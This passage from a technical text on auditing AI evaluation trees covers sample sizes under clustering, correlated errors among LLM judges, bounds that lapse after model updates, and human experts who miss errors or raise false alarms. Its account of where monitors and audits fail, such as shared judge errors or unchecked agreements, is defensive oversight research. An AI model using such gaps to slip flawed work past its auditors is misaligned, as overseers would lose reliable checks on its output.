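When trees differ in size, the auditor can make a tree's chance of selection proportional to its number of nodes and audit the same number of nodes in each selected tree, which gives every node the same chance of being audited. Trees may also cluster, for example if one client submits 50 similar reports. The auditor then needs to sample clients independently, rather than trees.

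Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues show how costs affect such a plan. They designed checks of household records kept by community health workers in Rwanda, with each worker's households as a cluster. Without clustering, the plan needed 20 households. With ρ = 0.1, it could use one household from each of 20 workers, or 15 from each of three. If each worker added $500 to the cost and each household $10, the cheapest plan was 15 households from each of three workers, at $1,950. At $300 per worker and $50 per household, the cheapest plans cost $3,000, with nine households from each of four workers or six from each of five. For another $500, checking four households from each of seven workers would keep the risks within their limits even if ρ were 0.15. An auditor who is unsure about ρ has a similar reason to audit more trees than the formula recommends.

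### Errors that one model makes everywhere

A model can also make errors in different trees for the same reason, for example because it always misreads tables with merged cells. This alone doesn't invalidate a bound on the model's error rate, because if the mix of documents stays the same, a random sample of past trees should contain such tables about as often as future trees will. But it matters when one AI judgment is supposed to catch another's mistake. A parent node that uses the same model may accept the table errors its leaves make, and a vote among several models helps less if they share the weakness.

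Recent experiments suggest that different models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The design-effect formula, applied to judges instead of nodes, shows that nine such judges provide as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72% of 1,000 items, while a simulation with independent votes predicted about 94%.

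Better models may share even more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses for which the better response was known. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. In contrast, *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels and measured an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Using models from several companies may therefore help somewhat, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

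The correlation can remove most of the benefit of a vote. Three independent judges that are each wrong 1% of the time produce a wrong majority about 0.03% of the time, as calculated earlier. If their errors instead had a correlation of 0.56, any given pair would both be wrong about 0.56% of the time. The majority would then be wrong at least that often, which is about 19 times the rate for independent judges. This is only an illustration, because the correlation was measured among less accurate judges.

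Judges of very different ability may complement each other better. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the error correlation between a frontier model and a smaller open-weight model was only 0.07. Adding five such smaller models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the effective number describes variance and does not predict a majority's accuracy. The enlarged panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the smaller models made many more mistakes.

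An average correlation can make judges look more independent even as their agreement becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on pairs where a group of judges with the same bias had strongly supported the wrong response. As the share of reversed pairs rose to 20%, the correlation among all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, but accuracy on decisions with at least 75% agreement also fell, to 79%.

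The same experiments show that counting related judgments as separate evidence can change a test's result. Each sample had 1,000 votes from ten judges on 100 pairs. In 28% of the samples from one category of pairs, a test found a significant difference when it treated the votes as 1,000 observations but not when it treated the pairs as 100 observations. An auditor who checks three verdicts on each of 20 passages and reports 60 independent audits makes a similar mistake.

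### Results that need independence and results that don't

The union bound is valid however errors cluster, but it needs error rates that hold for future trees. If the auditor estimated those rates from many nodes in a few trees with the ordinary binomial formula, the rates may be too low. A stratified estimate stays unbiased when errors cluster, but its standard error can be too small.

Multiplying the accuracies of separate steps generally gives the wrong probability that every step is right. The accuracies of Kohli's nine models ranged from 64% to 72%. Multiplying them predicts that all nine would be right on about 29 of the 1,000 items, but they were all right on 290. Multiplying their error rates predicts that all nine would be wrong on 0.04 items, but they were all wrong on 51.

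Multiplication can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on the roll-up rule. If one error is enough to make the final verdict wrong, clustering usually helps because it puts several errors in the same tree. In the earlier example with 224 nodes and a 1% error rate, only 11% of root verdicts would be right if errors were independent, but 99% would be right if all the errors were in 1% of the trees. If a wrong verdict requires several judges to fail together, multiplying their error rates can greatly understate the risk.

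### When a bound expires

A bound on future trees applies to a particular model, set of instructions, tree structure and mix of documents. A new version of the model requires new audits, even if nothing else has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a system that scored research proposals. The replacement changed which proposals made up 59% of the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five changes of model version in essay scoring and found a significant shift in severity each time. Agreement with the reference scores rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6, so an auditor can't assume that an update is at least as accurate as the version before it.

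The error rate can also change while the model stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) uses *judge drift* to mean a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the intended human standard as the cases change. In the earlier hypothetical, an evaluator got 15% of table-reading leaves wrong and 0.5% of the others. With tables making up a tenth of the leaves, its overall error rate was about 2%. If tables made up 40%, the rate would be 6.3%, above a 5% limit that the evaluator had previously met. An auditor who has separate bounds for the two types can recalculate the overall bound for the new shares without new audits, as long as neither type has become harder.

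Retraining can change the inputs as well. Wu and colleagues describe *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which a model receives inputs unlike those it saw in training because the system itself has changed. In their tree, each model trained on summaries from an earlier model but later had to combine its own. They expected the shift to be worse higher in the tree but did not measure it systematically. The change can help, since they found that further training on leaves generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1.

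Replacing only the leaf model in an evaluation tree also invalidates the bounds for the levels above, because experts audited those nodes with different inputs, even if the nodes themselves still use the same model. If only the root model is replaced, the bounds for the lower levels remain valid, provided that no lower node receives the root's output. The root then needs new audits, and the engineer has to measure the lower levels' influence again, because the new root may react differently to their errors.

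If experts recorded their own pass-or-fail verdicts in earlier leaf audits, a computer can compare a new model's verdicts on the same passages with those records, without further expert time. For a fixed model that played no part in choosing the sample, 59 matches on passages from different documents would give the usual 5% bound, as long as the documents still represent future work. The developer must not have used those passages to train or select the model. Old audits of upper nodes are harder to reuse because a new leaf model may give those nodes inputs that the experts never judged.

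## When the experts themselves make mistakes

Every bound so far assumes that the expert is right about each node. Real experts sometimes miss errors and sometimes mark correct nodes as wrong. An expert's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of wrong nodes they mark as wrong, and their *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of correct nodes they mark as wrong. Missed errors make an evaluator look better than it is, which can make the bound too low, while false alarms make it look worse, which can make a good evaluator fail.

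### Missed errors

Suppose for now that the experts raise no false alarms. If a share p of nodes is wrong, an audit of a random node finds an error only when the node is wrong and the expert notices, which has probability s × p. Replacing p with s × p in the zero-failure formula gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − s × p).

If experts catch only 70% of errors, ruling out a 5% error rate takes 85 clean audits instead of 59. Fifty-nine clean audits would rule out only an error rate of 7.1% or higher.

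| Sensitivity | Clean audits to rule out 5% | Clean audits to rule out 1% | Chance that an evaluator with a 5% error rate passes 59 audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 59 | 299 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 66 | 332 | 6.6% |
| 80% | 74 | 373 | 9.0% |
| 70% | 85 | 427 | 12% |
| 50% | 119 | 598 | 22% |

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) planned their sample this way in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They looked for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as broken tools or leaked answers, by reading records of the agents at work. To rule out a 5% rate of flawed records after finding none, they called for about 75 human reviews, assuming 80% sensitivity, or about 120 AI scanner reviews, assuming 50%. They described both assumptions as conservative.

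The formula requires the experts' average sensitivity over the evaluator's real errors, and an average of 70% may include some kinds of error that experts never catch. Mohl and colleagues report that their scanners found some flaws that would have been difficult or impossible for human reviewers to identify unaided. If a new version of the evaluator made more errors of that kind, the same experts would have a lower average sensitivity.

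Imperfect sensitivity also means that auditing every node no longer reveals exactly how many are wrong. If experts with 70% sensitivity audit all 200 leaves of the book-sized tree and find no errors, they can rule out three or more wrong leaves with 95% confidence, but not one or two. If two leaves were wrong, the experts would miss both with probability 0.3², or 9%.

An auditor can measure the experts' sensitivity by planting known errors among the nodes they check, without telling them which ones. If the experts catch 35 of 50, the estimated sensitivity is 70%, but the true value could be lower. To allow for this, the auditor can split the permitted 5% chance of error equally between the claim about sensitivity and the claim the audits are meant to support. This gives a lower bound of 55% on sensitivity and raises the number of clean audits required from 85 to 132. Planted errors may also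 be easier to spot than real ones. Mohl and colleagues created artificial flaws because real ones were rare, but used them only to develop their scanners, not in the final evaluation.

### False alarms and the second look

With false alarms, the share of nodes that experts mark as wrong is

r = s × p + f × (1 − p).

For a perfect evaluator, p is zero, so r equals f. If f is 2%, it passes the 85-audit plan only 18% of the time. Allowing a few errors in the sample doesn't solve the problem, because the share of marked nodes approaches a value of at least f as the sample grows. An auditor who takes the experts' marks at face value therefore can't certify an error rate below f, however many nodes the experts check. If s is 70% and f is 2%, an evaluator with a true error rate of 1% would appear to have an error rate of 2.7%.

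The remedy is to have every marked node checked again, preferably by another expert. With a good evaluator, experts mark few nodes, an average of 1.7 in 85 audits if f is 2%, so this adds little work. If the reviewer dismisses all the false alarms and confirms all the real errors, the formula in the previous section applies again. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a tenth of the real errors, the overall sensitivity falls from 70% to 63%, and the plan needs 94 clean audits.

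A second look may also be more reliable than the original audit, because the second expert only has to check one specific objection. Some evidence for this comes from an AI verifier of mathematical proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the same model judged whole solutions and individual proposed errors. On research-level problems, the model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of good cases from bad. Human experts may not show the same difference.

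### Correcting an estimate for both kinds of mistake

An auditor who wants an estimate rather than a bound can solve the equation for r to get the true error rate:

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. It has the same form as the earlier correction for AI judges, but s and f now describe how often experts mark nodes as wrong. If experts mark 8 of 200 nodes, s is 70% and f is 2%, the corrected estimate is 0.02/0.68, or 2.9%. If they mark 3 of 200, the formula gives −0.7%, which means the audits have not distinguished the evaluator from a perfect one.

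As with AI judges, the formula cannot be used when s equals f, because the marks then give no information about errors. Choi and colleagues also note that if the experts' reliability is unknown, one label per answer is generally not enough to determine the true accuracy. The auditor then needs further assumptions, repeated labels or *adjudication*, in which someone decides the correct answer after a disagreement.

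Even when s and f are known, correcting for them makes the estimate less precise. In the example with 8 marks in 200, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, and an auditor would need about 2.9 times as many audits as with perfect experts for the same precision. If the auditor has measured f on only 100 correct nodes, uncertainty in f adds another standard error of about 2 points. More audits of the evaluator can't reduce this second error, so the correction replaces the floor at f with one that depends on how precisely the auditor knows f. Choi and colleagues make the same point about human reliability in general.

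The earlier methods that use AI scores also inherit the experts' mistakes. If a developer treats imperfect expert labels as the truth when measuring an AI judge, the result is how often the judge agrees with the experts, not how often it is right.

### The human check of *Mind2Web 2*

The check of the AI judge in *Mind2Web 2*, the benchmark of web research tasks, shows how much an audit's result depends on a second look at the judgments. The researchers picked 15 tasks at random and took two answers to each, from different AI systems, leaving out answers that had failed completely. A human evaluator who knew the tasks well but had not helped to build the judge first reviewed the 15 rubrics without seeing any answers. The evaluator accepted all of them, with minor suggestions about partial credit on two, and then made the 720 leaf judgments by hand. Of these, 35 differed from the judge's.

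An experienced developer of the judge re-examined those 35 cases and discussed them with the evaluator. They concluded that the evaluator had made the mistake in 27. In one case, two cited web pages gave different years, 2016 and 2017, and the rules required only one supporting source. The judge was wrong in the remaining seven. It was too strict or too lenient in three, and in the other four it could not access information inside collapsed sections of a web page.

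If all 35 differences count as errors, the error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% upper bound of 6.4%. If only the seven count, the rate is 1.0% and the upper bound is 1.8%. Both bounds assume that the 720 leaves are independent, but the leaves came from only 30 answers, about 24 per answer. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the variance of the estimated error rate would be 3.3 times as large as it would be with independent leaves (a design effect of 3.3), so both bounds are probably too low.

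If the developer's decisions were right, the evaluator wrongly flagged 27 of the 713 leaves that the judge got right, or 3.8%. At that rate, an evaluation tree with no errors would pass 59 audits by this evaluator only about 10% of the time. *Mind2Web 2* attributes the mistakes to the complexity of checking claims in long answers, and the same difficulty would affect many leaf audits.

The figure of seven depends on the developer, who had experience building such judges and could see which verdict was the machine's. If the developer had wrongly blamed the evaluator in five of the 27 cases, the correct count would be 12 and the upper bound would be 2.7%. An adjudicator who doesn't know which verdict is the machine's has less opportunity to favor either one.

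Re-examining only the disagreements also introduces a bias that blind adjudication can't remove. A leaf passes or fails, so a disagreement means that either the human evaluator or the judge is wrong. Both may also be wrong when they agree, since a plausible but false claim in an answer could easily mislead them both. Nobody rechecked the 685 agreements, so the re-examination could only lower the error count. If the evaluator caught 70% of the judge's errors, the seven found imply a total of about ten, and the upper bound rises from 1.8% to 2.6%. If the evaluator caught 50%, the total would be 14 and the bound 3.6%.

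Rechecking a random sample of the agreements would limit this bias, but it takes many checks when shared errors are rare. If a reliable expert rechecked 238 of the 685 agreements and found no errors, that would rule out seven or more shared errors with 95% confidence. Even then, the total number of errors could be almost twice the reported number.

### How often experts agree

Agreement between two experts gives a rough idea of how reliable either of them is. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, professionals wrote finance and law questions and lists of criteria for grading the answers. For 101 of these tasks, two experts and several AI judges each marked which criteria the responses of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had met. The researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and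 1 for perfect agreement.

The two experts agreed with each other about as well as two of the three AI judges agreed with them. The experts had a kappa of 0.589 with each other, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.605 with the experts, o4-mini 0.603 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.535. On macro F1, another measure of agreement, the experts were slightly ahead, with 0.813 against 0.802 for the best model.

If the experts marked about half of the criteria as met, a kappa of 0.589 means that they agreed on 79% of them. Two equally accurate people whose mistakes are independent would agree that often if each was right 88% of the time. A false-alarm rate of 12% is far too high to certify a 5% error rate without a second check. If the experts tended to make the same mistakes, they were less accurate than 88%. But some of the disagreement may instead come from unclear criteria, and some criteria may have no single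 right answer. The bound on the top-level error rate assumes that every node has one.

Experts seem to have disagreed less about which criteria to use than about how to apply them. An independent expert accepted 93.9% of the *PRBench* criteria as valid. This kind of figure is sometimes the easiest to find in a benchmark's description, but it doesn't measure how reliably experts apply the criteria.

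Wu and colleagues found similar agreement among the labelers who read entire books. Pairs of labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries was better, where guessing would give 50%. By the same calculation as before, each would be right about 89% of the time. Preferring one summary to another is partly a matter of taste, so audits with a definite question might be more accurate. But these labelers disagreed even after spending more than 12 hours on each book, which suggests that experts make mistakes in whole-tree audits too. With a sensitivity of 70%, the number of whole-tree audits needed rises from 59 to 85, and at 13 hours each, the total rises from about 770 hours to about 1,100.

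### Reliability at higher levels

Experts may be less reliable near the root, but the evidence is thin. Wu and colleagues observed that the input summaries got worse toward the top of the tree, and that labelers agreed less when they judged those summaries less coherent. The paper lists noisy comparisons at higher levels as one possible reason why training on the full tree had not improved the model. It does not report agreement by level, so the size of the effect is unknown.

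The effect might not appear in every evaluation tree. If the roll-up rule is "all must pass", an expert doing a local audit can check an upper node by glancing at the answers below it. Experts are more likely to struggle when they check a judgment that an AI model wrote after weighing contradictory verdicts. In a whole-subtree audit, they also have to keep far more material in mind.

If experts are equally sensitive at every level, the auditor needs more audits everywhere but can divide them as before. If sensitivity differs, nₕ audits at height h provide only as much evidence as sₕ × nₕ perfect ones. The joint bound after clean samples becomes

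Σ Aₕpₕ < 3 × the largest value of Aₕ/(sₕnₕ),

so the auditor should divide the audits in proportion to Aₕ/sₕ instead of Aₕ. The next table applies this to the earlier 294-audit plan for a top-level limit of 5%, without decomposition errors. The sensitivities are assumptions.

| Height | Assumed sensitivity | Audits with perfect experts | Audits with these experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (leaves) | 90% | 120 | 133 |
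| 1 | 80% | 60 | 75 |
| 2 | 70% | 54 | 77 |
| 3 (root) | 60% | 60 | 100 |
| Total | | 294 | 385 |

The roots' share rises from 20% to 26%. For an estimate, the cost-adjusted rule still works if the auditor replaces the standard deviation Sₕ with √(rₕ(1 − rₕ))/(sₕ − fₕ), which also moves audits toward levels where experts are unreliable. But if sₕ is close to fₕ at some level, the formula assigns that level a huge number of nearly worthless audits, and it makes more sense to give experts more time per node or a clearer question.

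### A second audit or a new node

An auditor with spare hours can have experts check more nodes or recheck the same ones. The next table compares four plans that each rule out a 5% error rate with 95% confidence. It assumes that every expert has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, that experts make mistakes independently, and that a second look takes as long as an audit and is always right.

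| Plan | Nodes | Audits | Chance that a perfect evaluator passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One expert per node | 85 | 85 | 18% |
| One expert per node, with a second look at marked nodes | 85 | about 87 | 100% |
| Two experts per node, an error if either marks it | 65 | 130 | 7% |
| Two experts per node, an error only if both mark it | 121 | 242 | 95% |

Auditing every node twice is a poor use of time in this comparison. Counting a node as wrong if either expert marks it raises the sensitivity to 91%, but this takes 45 more audits than the single-expert plan and produces more false alarms. When errors are rare, double auditing is a poor use of time at any sensitivity, because the second expert adds evidence only on wrong nodes that the first one missed, while auditing a new node gives another chance to find an error.

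Rechecking marked nodes also makes the estimated error rate more precise. In the earlier example, experts marked 4% of nodes as wrong and the true error rate was 2.9%. Rechecking only the marked nodes would cut the variance of the corrected estimate by about half. Achieving the same reduction without rechecking would take about twice as many audits.

Repeating whole audits makes more sense when there are no new nodes left to audit. To show with 95% confidence that a finished book-sized tree has no wrong leaf, three experts who each catch 70% of errors would all have to audit all 200 leaves and find nothing, since all three would miss a given error 2.7% of the time. At 4 minutes per leaf, the three audits would take 40 hours in total.

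Double audits can also measure sensitivity. Suppose two experts check the same 2,000 nodes, each finds 14 real errors, and 10 of these are the same. Each expert caught 10 of the other's 14, which puts sensitivity at about 71% if their mistakes are independent. The total number of errors is then about 14 × 14/10, or 20, of which they found 18 between them. Errors that are hard for everyone to spot would make the sensitivity look too high, just as shared mistakes stayed hidden in the *Mind2Web 2* check. The method also needs many nodes when errors are rare, so planting errors is usually quicker, though less realistic.

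After an expert has recorded an unassisted verdict, an AI model could raise sensitivity by proposing specific errors in the nodes the expert passed, which a second expert could then check. To protect the bound, the model's proposals should only be able to add to the list of errors, never to remove one that an expert has found. A misleading proposal might then cause a false alarm, but the plan would still find at least as many real errors as it would without the model.
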